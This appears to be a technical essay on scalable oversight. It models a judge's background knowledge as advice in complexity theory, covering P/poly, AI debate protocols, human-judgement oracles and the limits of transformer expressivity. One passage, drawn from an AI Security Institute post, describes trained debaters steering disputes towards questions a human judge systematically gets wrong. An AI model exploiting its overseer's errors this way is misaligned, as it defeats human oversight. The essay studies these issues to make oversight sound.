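# Nonuniform advice as a formal model of an evaluator's background knowledge

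## Judges, knowledge and computation with advice

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisors to do, or even check, unaided. In most schemes, a judge decides whether an answer is right. The judge may be a person or a fairly weak program. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, the same role is called the verifier, and oversight researchers have borrowed many theorems from that field.

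A judge can fail because it lacks a relevant fact or because it lacks the time to work out what the facts imply. Suppose two pharmacists each check an AI system's proposal to put a patient on a new drug. The first does not know that the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm. A colleague could supply that fact in one sentence, but another week of thinking would not help. The second has every relevant fact, but the patient already takes twenty medicines and the danger depends on which of them act together. Twenty medicines allow more than a million combinations, too many for the pharmacist to check in the hour available.

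Complexity theory has a similar-looking pair of resources, running time and advice. Advice is a string that a program receives along with the question, and it may depend on the question's length but not on which question of that length is asked. We can use advice as a formal model of what a judge knows beforehand, but the theorems about advice concern problems and machines, so every use of them to describe a judge of AI work is an interpretation and needs its own defence.

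Philosophers know the second pharmacist's trouble as the problem of logical omniscience. Many formal accounts of knowledge imply that whoever knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, which is true of nobody. As Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Aaronson also borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few could name the prime factors of 1591 on request, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson's partial remedy is to ask which infinite families of questions someone can answer in reasonable time, instead of asking about single questions. Complexity theory studies such families.

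### Time, memory and witnesses

We can represent a question as a string x of n bits. A yes-or-no problem assigns a correct answer to every string of every length. A program runs in polynomial time if there are constants c and k such that it stops within c × n^k steps on every question of n bits. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time programs solve. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers runs in polynomial time, since it takes about n^2 steps. For the reverse task of splitting an n-digit number into primes, the fastest method known in 2011 takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, according to Aaronson, which grows faster than any polynomial.

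Treating polynomial time as efficient is a crude convention. A method that took 1.00000001^n steps would be far quicker in practice than one that took n^10000, and perfect play on an ordinary chessboard counts as a constant amount of work because the board never grows. Aaronson defends the convention on the empirical ground that polynomial time has coincided with "efficient in practice" often enough for theorists to be comfortable equating the two. Anyone who models a pharmacist's hour as polynomial time accepts the same approximation.

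NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a judge can check quickly with help. A problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time program V such that the answer to x is yes exactly when V(x, w) = 1 for some string w, called a witness, of length polynomial in n. For satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true, the witness is such a setting. Finding one may be very hard, but a prover, a more powerful party whom the judge does not trust, can do it, and the judge can then check the setting by substituting the values. The definition does not require witnesses for "no" answers, so if no setting works, there may be no short string that demonstrates it. Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can ignore the witness, and complexity theorists generally assume that the converse is false.

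PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it runs. Such a program can reuse the same memory to try every possible witness in turn, so PSPACE contains NP. PSPACE also includes deciding who wins a board game whose number of moves is polynomial in the size of the board, and counting exactly how many primes have at most n bits.

### One string for each length

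Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced advice into complexity theory in *Some Connections between Nonuniform and Uniform Complexity Classes* (1980) and returned to it in *Turing machines that take advice* (1982). They considered the possibility that satisfiability has no single fast program but might still be manageable, because for each length some short program handles every formula of that length. The definition of P leaves out this possibility.

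Their definition uses one polynomial-time program M and an infinite list of strings a_1, a_2, a_3 and so on, where the length of a_n is at most some polynomial in n. The program and the strings together solve a problem if

M(x, a_n) = the correct answer to x, for every x of length n.

P/poly is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with a polynomial amount of advice. As *Circuits and Karp-Lipton* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2016) explains, the part of the name before the slash gives the kind of program, and the part after it gives the amount of advice.

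Advice and witnesses are both extra strings, but a prover chooses a witness w to fit a given question, whereas the advice a_n is fixed before the question and has to serve all 2^n questions of length n. According to lecture notes from Boston University, advice compensates for this restriction because the same string helps with "no" answers as much as with "yes" answers. M can also rely on its advice without checking it, since the definition supplies the right string, but it has to check a witness because the prover may be lying.

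The limit on length keeps the definition from becoming trivial. With 2^n bits, a_n could be the truth table, which lists the correct answer to every question of length n, and M would only need to look up the entry for x. A tutorial from the University of Toronto (2013) gives this reason for keeping advice polynomial. It also offers a motivation close to the idea of background knowledge: programmers usually write for inputs of a particular size and build in "some tacit knowledge about these inputs", perhaps statistics or a hunch. The tutorial was written for a cryptography course and aimed to give code-breakers every plausible help, so it lends some support to interpreting advice as knowledge but was not meant to establish that interpretation.

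Testing whether a number is prime shows what advice can look like. The Miller–Rabin test takes a number N and a second number, the base, and runs a fast arithmetic check that every prime passes. For any composite N, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that it is composite, but different composites need different bases. The program normally picks bases at random and accepts a small risk of error. If it repeats the test until that risk is below 2^-n for each n-bit number, the risks add up to less than 1, because there are at most 2^n such numbers. At least one sequence of random choices must therefore give the right verdict on all of them, and that sequence can serve as a_n. For 32-bit numbers, the bases 2, 7 and 61 are enough. Primality also has a polynomial-time method that needs no advice, so the example illustrates the form of advice and not its power. The Toronto tutorial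 uses the same counting argument to show that advice can replace randomness in every polynomial-time program that errs on each question with probability at most one third.

P/poly can also be defined using circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into one output bit, and its size is the number of gates. A problem has polynomial-size circuits if for each n there is a circuit C_n, of size at most some polynomial in n, that answers every question of length n correctly. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, prove that the problems with polynomial-size circuits are exactly the problems in P/poly.

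- From circuits to advice: let a_n be a written description of C_n. A polynomial-time program M can read the description and work out the value of each gate on x in turn.
- From advice to circuits: fix n, and suppose M stops within T steps on inputs (x, a) of the relevant lengths. First rearrange M so that the positions it reads at each step do not depend on the input, which raises the running time to about T^2 at most. Each step now depends on a constant number of earlier ones, so a constant number of gates can reproduce it. Joined together, these pieces form a circuit D_n(x, a) of polynomial size. Finally, set the input wires for a permanently to the bits of a_n, which Arora and Barak call hardwiring. The result is C_n.

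A model of computation is uniform if one fixed program handles questions of every length, and nonuniform if the advice, or the circuit, may change with the length. *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a Computational Complexity blog post on the 1980 paper, gives the example of a circuit for 27-bit questions that has no relation to the circuit for 28-bit ones. Arora and Barak show that P/poly shrinks back to P if a polynomial-time program must be able to print C_n, the circuit for n-bit questions, when given n written as a string of n ones. Whatever P/poly adds to P therefore depends on strings that no polynomial-time program could produce.

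That last fact is the best formal reason to think of advice as knowledge. A polynomial-time program cannot always compute a_n, just as the first pharmacist cannot work out the side effect by thinking harder.

### Debate and its judge

The best-known formal model of a judge of AI work does not include advice. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements before a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. The researchers regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

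Their example of counting primes shows how little the judge may have to do. Alice announces how many primes there are up to some large number, at most 2^n, and how many there are up to half of it. If her total is false, her count for the lower or upper half must be too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks the false part. After about n rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and test that number for primality, whereas counting the primes directly would mean checking up to 2^n candidates.

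Irving and colleagues replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. If H answers the question q alone, it can solve the problems in P. If one agent supplies a string x and H checks it, they can solve problems of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1", which make up NP. If a second agent can reply with any y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to achieve them.

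Nothing in this model represents the judge's knowledge. H receives the question and the debate, and everything else it uses has to be in its code. This omission is easy to overlook because the theorem lets one choose a suitable polynomial-time judge after fixing the problem in PSPACE, so whatever the judge must understand about that problem is built into H from the start. A fixed program can hold any fixed stock of facts, but not one that grows with the length of the question. The model therefore fits the second pharmacist well but does not fit the first at all.

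Outside the theorem, Irving and colleagues worry about a judge who must settle a dispute over a proof full of unfamiliar terms. They could not easily build debaters that reason better than the judge, so in their experiment they gave the debaters more information instead. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and each revealed three of its pixels to a classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. But the hidden pixels were part of the question, and advice cannot depend on the question. The experiment therefore concerns a third deficit, a judge who has not seen the whole case, and gives little guidance about missing background knowledge.

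Later work has mostly changed the computational side. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's work and lets the verifier consult human judgements a fixed number of times. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) pursues similar efficiency with a single prover. The 2018 result remains the usual reference point, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) restates it as DEBATE = PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) does include advice, as its main theorem concerns PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with polynomial advice.

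In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that this literature mostly treats the AI system's advantage as largely computational. They think the advantage is more likely to lie in facts about the world that the system has learned and people have not. As far as anyone knows, a standard (if need be quantum) machine can efficiently simulate every physical computer, so even a very capable system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest NP problems. A system that appears to do so has probably learned something about which cases tend to arise in nature. This is an argument against modelling debaters as having unlimited computing power, but it does not remove the computational gap. A system that can run n^3 steps is still far ahead of a judge who can run n, and the second pharmacist would be stuck even if the AI system were only a thousand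 times faster. Still, if Lechner and colleagues are even partly right, a model of the judge needs a way to represent knowledge.

Advice is the obvious candidate for a formal model of background knowledge. In this model, the first pharmacist has enough time but lacks the right advice string a_n, while the second has a_n but lacks time. The correspondence is not exact, if only because a string can store the result of a long calculation as easily as a fact about a drug. We need to test how closely the distinction between lacking knowledge and lacking computation matches the one between lacking advice and lacking time.

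## Writing the judge down: program, advice, question and oracle

To test whether advice behaves like knowledge, we must first decide which parts of a judge's knowledge to write as advice. A pharmacist who checks an AI system's proposal draws on training in how to read a chart, a memory of side effects, the patient's records, the reasons the system gives and perhaps a phone call to a cardiologist. A formal model can put these, respectively, in the program, the advice, the question, the witness and an oracle, which answers single queries without showing how. The choice matters because a fact that fits easily in one place may not fit in another.

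We can write the judge's verdict on a question x of n bits as

M^O(x, a_n, w), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

M, a_n and w are the program, advice and witness from the definitions of P/poly and NP, and the superscript means that M may query the oracle O as it runs. The judge solves a problem if one program and one list of advice strings work for every x, meaning that at least one witness leads to the verdict 1 exactly when the correct answer is yes. When the correct answer is no, the judge must therefore reject every witness. The five places differ in when the judge has their contents and how far it can trust them.

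| Place | When the judge has it | Trusted? | Can it depend on the question? | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program M | Before any question, and the same for every length | Yes | No | Methods and general rules |
| Advice a_n | Before the question | Yes | Only on its length | Expertise acquired before the case |
| Question x | At the start of the case | Yes | It is the question | The case file |
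| Witness w | After the question | No | Yes | Reasons from an interested party |
| Oracle O | During the judgement, one query at a time | Usually | Its answers can, because M writes queries after reading x | A colleague, a database or a measurement |

### Placing a fact

The distinction between program and advice matters only across many input lengths. For 20-bit questions alone, one could copy a_20 into the code of M and do without advice. Over all lengths, M is a single finite text, so it suits the parts of a judge's competence that don't change as the field grows, such as arithmetic or the habit of looking for interactions between drugs. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the program corresponds to a set of rules and instructions in natural language. Advice suits a stock of facts that grows with the field.

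Question length is an odd way to index expertise. The definition allows a_400 and a_401 to have nothing in common, yet a doctor uses the same pharmacology whether a patient's chart fills 400 bits or 401. It helps to read n as the size of a domain, so that a_n is what the judge knows about a field with 2^n possible cases.

Facts about the case itself cannot be advice, because we choose a_n before anyone knows which patient will come in. The advice can contain the rule that the drug is dangerous for people with poor kidney function, but not the fact that this patient's kidneys work poorly. If the model leaves that fact out altogether, two patients could have the same description x although the drug is safe for only one of them. The judge would then have no single correct answer to x to find, however much advice it had. Anything that varies from case to case and changes the right answer must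 therefore be in x, or x must identify the patient well enough for M to query an oracle about them.

Irving and colleagues similarly argue that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. When a question is too long for a judge to read, such as a 10-gigapixel image or the whole internet, they let the debaters reveal small parts of it, on the condition that a revealed part cannot be a lie. The fact then stays in x, and the debater only shows the judge where to look.

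A witness can work in the same way. If the AI system replies that the kidneys are failing and cites a blood test in the chart, the pharmacist can check the chart. If the chart has no blood test, the claim cannot serve as a witness, because a lying prover could make it about a healthy patient too. For the same reason, a case summary that the AI system has written belongs in w, even if it looks like part of the file.

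General knowledge can also arrive as a witness. Irving and colleagues imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice rules out Bali because the person's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not know about this service. The fact would have been advice if the judge had already known it, but because it comes from Bob, the judge must check it, or at least expect Alice to attack it if it is false. A fact's place in the model therefore depends on who supplied it and when, as well as on its content.

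The AI system's plan can go in the question x or in the witness w, and the two choices define different problems. If x contains the plan, the judge decides whether that plan is right, and a "no" is final. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* instead treats the plan as w and uses x to describe the task it is meant to solve. The decision problem is then whether any acceptable plan exists, and rejecting one plan does not settle it.

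### A registry of a million compounds

Suppose a registry contains 2^20 = 1,048,576 compounds, and the judge must say whether each one is toxic. Every compound has a 20-bit code, so n = 20, and each bit records whether the compound has a certain structural feature. The truth table has one bit per compound, so it is 1,048,576 bits long. The judge gets 10,000 bits of advice, which is 25n^2 and slightly less than 1% of the table.

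The judge could use its advice to list exceptions to a rule. Suppose M contains the rule that a compound is toxic if it has both the third and the seventh feature. At 20 bits per code, the advice has room for 500 exceptions. To judge x, the program applies the rule, then reverses the answer if x is in the list. If the codes are in numerical order, the search takes about nine comparisons. This judge makes no mistakes as long as the true table differs from the rule for at most 500 compounds. Because the order of the list carries no information, a tighter encoding could fit about 850 exceptions, still fewer than one compound in a thousand.

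A counting argument limits what any 10,000 bits of advice can do, even if there are much better uses for them than a list of exceptions. Once we fix M, each advice string produces exactly one table of answers, so the judge can produce at most 2^10,000 different tables. Each compound can be toxic or not independently of the others, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. The judge can get at most a fraction 2^-1,038,576 of them entirely right. This argument doesn't depend on running time, so it also applies to a judge that can compute for ever. A judge working alone needs 2^n bits of advice to handle every possible table on n-bit questions, as many bits as the table itself.

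In *QMA/qpoly ⊆ PSPACE/poly*, Aaronson illustrates this with a graduate student called Bob. Bob's adviser is all-knowing and well-meaning but too busy to find out what any student is working on, so every student gets the same advice. For Bob to be able to answer any n-bit thesis question, whatever the truth table, the advice must be 2^n bits long. Aaronson adds that the length must still be proportional to 2^n even if the adviser can choose the advice at random and Bob only needs to be right with probability two thirds on each question.

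The registry shows why tolerating errors helps so little. If the judge is right about each compound with probability at least two thirds, it gets at least two thirds of the table right on average, so some fixed advice string does at least that well. At most about 2^962,903 tables agree with a given table in at least two thirds of their entries. Strings of length a can therefore cover at most 2^(a + 962,903) tables, and covering every possible table takes at least 85,673 bits of advice, more than eight times what our judge has. A prover's help relaxes the bound somewhat, since a longer witness can partly make up for shorter advice.

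The argument proves that the judge fails on almost every table, but it leaves open whether the actual toxicity table is one of them. Toxicity has causes, so a rule may predict some of the table, but the number of exceptions to the best available rule is an empirical question. The form of the question also matters. If the codes were serial numbers in order of registration, M could not apply a structural rule to x, and the advice would have to supply the missing information.

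A table of about a million bits takes up 128 kilobytes, which any phone can store. The gap becomes serious as n grows. With 40-bit codes, the same allowance of 25n^2 is 40,000 bits, while the truth table has more than a trillion.

### Asking an oracle

An oracle avoids the counting bound because the judge doesn't store the table. If the registry is online, M can send it the code x and receive the answer. Formally, an oracle is a function O from strings of some length l to 0 or 1. M writes down a query z and receives O(z) in one step, however hard O(z) would be to compute. M can choose each query based on x and earlier answers.

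van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2014), in *Turing Machines with One-sided Advice and the Acceptance of the co-RE Languages*, describe advice as a special kind of oracle, one whose response depends only on the length of the input. A program gains nothing by consulting it a second time. They also point out that advice of unlimited length would be as powerful as any oracle, since one string could store the answers to every query that the program might make on inputs of length n. For the online registry that string is the truth table. Advice is thus weaker than an oracle only because we limit its length, and a model that sets no limit has not really distinguished the two.

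An oracle is like a colleague who hears about the case and answers the judge's questions, while advice is like a course the judge took years ago. Work on debate has mostly used an oracle, and has used it to represent the human. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the oracle O represents human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results, sensor readings and the output of other software. *How to Avoid Debate* uses an oracle to represent human judgement or a database such as the web. These models are designed to keep the number of queries low, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise aims to solve a broad class of problems with few queries to a "human judgement oracle".

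The AI provers in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* can also query O, but their access represents what they have learned in training about how people judge things, so a prover's query is a prediction of a human answer. Only the verifier's queries take up a human rater's time.

A human oracle does not separate missing knowledge from missing computation. A query takes one step whether the person answers from memory or after a week of thought, so the pharmacist who had never heard of the side effect and the one who could not check a million combinations would both appear as functions that sometimes give the wrong answer. With advice, the modeller has to state what the judge knows, and M does the reasoning in the time available. The oracle's advantage is that nobody has to write an expert's knowledge down as a string. We can question a person without knowing how they reach their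 answers, and *How to Avoid Debate* gives this as the reason for using a black box.

A model can include both advice and an oracle. It seems sensible to use advice for the background knowledge whose effect we want to study, and the oracle for consultations during the case. If the oracle already contained the judge's expertise, the advice would be redundant.

Trust is also more complicated with a human oracle, since people make mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, represents the human as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers. It considers the assumption that this function is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. In the registry, ε = 0.001 allows wrong answers on 1,048 compounds. These errors would matter little if cases arrived at random, but debaters who knew which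 compounds the human gets wrong could steer every dispute towards them. The post therefore distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters would lead to, and a low error rate on the first is weak evidence of a low rate on the second. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare against. The reply was that expert teams with more time can supply better answers in some cases, which allows at least a partial check.

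Advice can contain errors too, and debaters could exploit them in the same way. But an auditor can read all of a 10,000-bit list before the judge uses it, which nobody can do with an oracle.

### Oracles with few entries

Some oracles are no more powerful than advice. A set S of strings is sparse if, for some polynomial p, it contains at most p(m) strings of each length m. An oracle for S reports whether a given string is in S. *P/poly, Sparse Sets, and Mahaney's Theorem* (Das, Diehl and Fusco, 2003) proves that P/poly is exactly the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with an oracle for some sparse set.

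- From a sparse oracle to advice: on a question of length n, the program only has time to write queries of polynomial length. S contains polynomially many strings that short, so a_n can list them all. Wherever the old program would have queried the oracle, the new one searches the list.
- From advice to a sparse oracle: for each n, put into S every string made of n ones, a marker and an opening segment of a_n. S is sparse because at most m of these strings have length m. The program first tests whether a_n begins with 0 or with 1 by querying both possibilities. It keeps the one that is in S, tries to extend it by a 0 and by a 1, and carries on until neither extension is in S. At that point it has the whole of a_n. Recovering 10,000 bits takes about 20,000 queries.

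The judge in the registry can therefore memorise its 500 exceptions or look them up in an oracle that reports which codes are on the list. If we interpret the theorem as a statement about people, knowing a short handbook by heart is equivalent to keeping it on the desk, provided the judge has time to consult it often. The choice between advice and oracle matters only for sources that no short string could replace. Such a source must have many entries, and they must lack any pattern that M could use to reconstruct them from a short string. For example, an oracle that reports whether a binary number is even answers yes for half of all strings, but M could work out each answer from the last bit.

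The number of lookups also matters. Suppose the judge gets only one, so M must turn x into a single string z and return the oracle's answer for z. Das and colleagues also prove Mahaney's theorem, which implies that no polynomial-time program can solve satisfiability this way with a sparse set unless P = NP. A handbook that is as good as memory when the judge can look up many entries may therefore be much less useful when the judge can check only one and must accept what it says.

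### Where existing models put the overseer

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, reverses the usual arrangement in debate theory by making the human the polynomial-time program and the AI model the oracle that the human can query during training. The post compares several training schemes by how hard a problem can be while the human still has a strategy that makes an optimally trained model always answer correctly. The human may use a different strategy for each problem, so whatever they need to know about the problem goes into the program, as it does for the judge of Irving and colleagues.

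Some commenters on the post object to this treatment of the human. One points out that a program can print a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in constant time if its code already contains the proof, so the existence of a fast program does not mean that anyone has it. The same commenter adds that estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design might need only polynomial time and still be beyond people who have not found the method. Another says that complexity classes limit how resource use grows with input size, whereas humans have fixed resources. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P.

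The Fermat example comes close to advice because it concerns a useful string that the judge may or may not have, but neither the post nor the discussion mentions advice or P/poly. UK AISI and the three papers with a human-judgement oracle do not represent the human's knowledge as advice either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues come closest to modelling background knowledge as advice, with their theorem about PSPACE/poly. They define debate for one function on n bits at a time, and everyone, including the verifier, knows the function. The verifier can therefore change with n, which is why the theorem involves advice. The advice comes from this mathematical setup, and they do not use it to describe what a person knows. A modeller who wants to use it that way still has to choose a limit on its length.

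## Setting how much advice the judge may have

The usual limit on the advice's length is a polynomial in n, but a person's knowledge does not grow with the length of the question. Let K be a single string, however long, that records everything a pharmacist knows. Suppose a polynomial-time program M solves some problem using K, so that M(x, K) is right for every x. We can then write a program M′ that has K in its code and gives the same answers from x alone. M′ also runs in polynomial time, so the problem was already in P.

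The argument works whether K is ten bits long or holds every pharmacology textbook. It also works if the advice changes at only finitely many lengths, because M′ can store the exceptions. Complexity classes describe what happens as n grows without limit, so no finite stock of facts affects them. The first pharmacist lacked one fact about a drug, yet polynomial-time judges can solve exactly the problems in P with or without that fact. The model is a serious misfit for a single person's knowledge, because advice adds to P only if it keeps changing as n grows, and no one person's knowledge does that.

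### One bit for each length

When advice may change with n, one bit for each length can be enough to solve a problem that no program can solve without advice. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let a_n be 1 if program n eventually stops when run without input, and 0 if it runs forever. Suppose the correct answer to every question of length n is a_n. A judge given a_n as advice only has to repeat it. A program that could answer these questions without advice would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

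The building-in argument does not apply here. M could easily contain both possible advice strings, but it would also need an infinite list of which string goes with which length. Similarly, someone could know two handbooks by heart and still need to be told which one to follow for each size of case. A theorem that allows a judge one bit for each length therefore allows an infinite amount of information in total.

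A single bit also matters for more ordinary problems. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have witnesses that a judge can check quickly. *One Bit of Advice* (2003) shows that one bit for each input length would let a judge quickly check witnesses for the "yes" answers too if and only if the polynomial hierarchy collapsed to the problems that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition. The polynomial hierarchy is the family of problems with any fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. Few complexity theorists expect such a collapse.

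### Advice short enough to guess

For satisfiability, by contrast, short advice doesn't make the problem solvable in polynomial time unless it already is. Karp and Lipton showed that if every problem in NP had a polynomial-time program with about log n bits of advice, then P would equal NP. The proof works because a judge can try every string that short. With 3 log n bits, there are about n^3 possible strings, or roughly a billion when n is 1,000.

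Suppose M decides satisfiability with c log n bits of advice. A program without advice can then proceed as follows.

1. Take a formula of n bits and go through all the possible advice strings, about n^c of them.
2. For each string a, use M to search for a setting that makes the formula true. Set the first variable to true, simplify the formula and ask M, with a as its advice, whether the result is satisfiable. If M answers no, set the variable to false instead. Continue with the next variable.
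3. Once every variable has a value, substitute the values into the original formula.
4. Answer yes if any advice string led to a setting that works.

If the formula is satisfiable, the correct string a_n leads to a working setting. A wrong string does no harm, because the check in step 3 rejects any setting that doesn't satisfy the formula. The simplified formulas must all be written with n bits, because a_n is reliable only for questions of that length. *Homework Sheet 4* (2021), from a University of Amsterdam course, lets students assume that this is possible. The number of calls to M is at most n^c times the number of variables, which is polynomial, so satisfiability and the rest of NP would be in P.

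The same search limits how much time longer advice can save. A judge of satisfiability with s bits of advice can do without them if it can work about 2^s times as long for each variable, so 20 bits save at most a factor of about a million. With (log n)^2 bits of advice, a formula of 1,000 bits already gives about 2^99 strings to try, and the search no longer runs in polynomial time.

The judge of satisfiability can recognise good advice by its results, but the judge in the halting example cannot tell which bit is right. Applied to oversight, this suggests that a small amount of background knowledge matters most where the judge cannot check an answer. "Small" is used here in the theorist's sense, which can still allow a billion possible handbooks, far more than a pharmacist could try.

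### Choosing a limit

A modeller who wants to keep the asymptotic theorems can replace the person with an institution whose records grow with its field, such as a drug regulator. The string a_n is then what the regulator has on file, and a polynomial limit on its length is an assumption about how fast the files grow with n. If each string up to a_n has at most p(n) bits, the regulator can keep all of them in about n × p(n) bits, which is still polynomial, so we can also assume that it never throws a file away. But the theorems then describe an infinite sequence of ever larger regulators, and a proof that they eventually fail may not apply to the one that exists.

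For an actual judge, it seems better to fix n and count the bits of the program, the bits of advice and the number of steps. If program bits were not counted, the modeller could move any fact into the code without raising the total. The second pharmacist's patient, for example, takes twenty medicines, and checking all 2^20 combinations at one per second would take about twelve days. But if harm only ever comes from pairs of drugs, the pharmacist could use a table of the dangerous pairs among 2,000 drugs, which takes up 1,999,000 bits of advice. The patient's medicines form only 190 pairs, so the check would then take just over three minutes, which is within the hour available.

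Circuit size would give a single number instead of three, but it is a poor measure here. A circuit with s gates takes about s log s bits to describe, so the number of gates mixes what the judge knows with how much work it does. Fixing n makes classes such as P and PSPACE meaningless, since at a fixed length a judge can solve any problem if its advice is long enough to hold the truth table. Results must instead take the form that no judge with a given number of advice bits and steps can solve the problem. Counting arguments easily give such results, but most theorems about complexity classes leave their constants unstated and so don't give them directly.

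Another possibility is to limit the advice to a slowly growing function such as log n, because people learn far more slowly than questions can grow. But for a question of a million bits, log n is only about 20 bits, less than three letters of text. Such a limit rules out any realistic expertise while still allowing the halting example. It is more useful for testing other results. If a conclusion about judges with polynomial advice still holds when they get one bit for each length, it probably comes from the infinite list of advice strings rather than from how much the judge knows.

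### A trained model's weights

The judge may be an AI model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they normally stay the same while it answers questions. They also hold what the model has learned, so it is natural to treat them as advice. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights stores 128 billion bits, too few for the truth table of an arbitrary problem on 37-bit questions, which are shorter than five characters of text.

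However, a single trained model is a finite string, so the building-in argument applies to it as much as to a person. Before using a theorem about what such models compute, we have to check what the theorem allows to change with n.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a fixed number of layers and produces the next token. In each layer, attention combines information from different positions. With chain-of-thought, the model writes intermediate tokens and uses them as input before it gives its answer. Two circuit classes describe transformers that answer without chain-of-thought. AC0 contains the problems solved by polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Constant depth means that a signal passes through a bounded number of gates, regardless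 of input length. TC0 also allows gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows completely new weights for each input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results in which one transformer handles every length, but the precision of its numbers may grow to about log n bits for inputs of length n. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) fixes the precision too and lengthens only the context window, the text the model can take in at once. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) fixes the window as well, so outside software must choose which tokens the model sees.

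| What changes with n | Tokens of reasoning | What the judge can solve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, freely | At most about log n | Only problems in AC0, or in TC0 if precision grows | Li and colleagues |
| All weights, freely | Polynomial | Exactly P/poly | Li and colleagues |
| Precision | None | Only problems in TC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Precision | Polynomial | Exactly P, for an idealised form of attention | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
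| Window, by a formula | Unlimited | Exactly PSPACE, if the window is polynomial | Li and Wang |
| Nothing; software summarises earlier text | Unlimited | At most what a constant amount of memory can decide | Cui and colleagues |
| Nothing; software keeps the text in a queue | Unlimited | Exactly what memory proportional to n can decide | Cui and colleagues |

The P/poly result shows how weights can serve as advice. Li and colleagues store a circuit in the position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place. Each position's encoding gives the current gate's number, the next gate's type, and the locations of the next gate's two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, the rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes the result as its next token, so a circuit with T gates takes about T tokens. The position encodings correspond to a_n and the other weights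 to the program M, although trained models don't divide this cleanly.

As with circuits, P/poly shrinks back to P if a program must generate the weights efficiently from n, so weights that change by such a rule do not count as advice. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) similarly lets the weights change with n as long as a program with very little memory can compute them. A fixed-depth transformer without chain-of-thought then stays within uniform TC0. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) constructs a new, deeper transformer whenever the limit on the length of the computation rises, but the construction also follows a fixed rule.

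A judge that has to answer at once may be unable to do some tasks even with unrestricted weights. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, which, under standard assumptions, constant-depth transformers cannot do without chain-of-thought. An overseer faces a similar task when it checks whether the conclusion of a long argument depends on a step that has turned out to be false. If connectivity lies outside the nonuniform version of TC0, the judge will need more reasoning steps, whatever weights are chosen for each input length.

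Li and colleagues defend using new weights for each input length partly because developers have often built larger models to handle longer inputs. In their experiments, they also trained models separately for each problem and sequence length. On the task of composing permutations of five objects, models without chain-of-thought mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing, whereas models with it did well. This supports the claim about serial steps, but it gives little reason to think that any developer could keep producing models for longer inputs forever. The theorem therefore suits a growing institution better than a single deployed judge.

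Cui and colleagues make a related objection to calling transformers Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation. They argue that a transformer whose window or precision must grow with the input is like a family of circuits, with a different model for each input length. A system with a fixed model cannot check x + y = z for numbers of every length if its software replaces earlier text with summaries of bounded length. The same kind of model can be Turing-complete if it has a memory that it can read and write freely.

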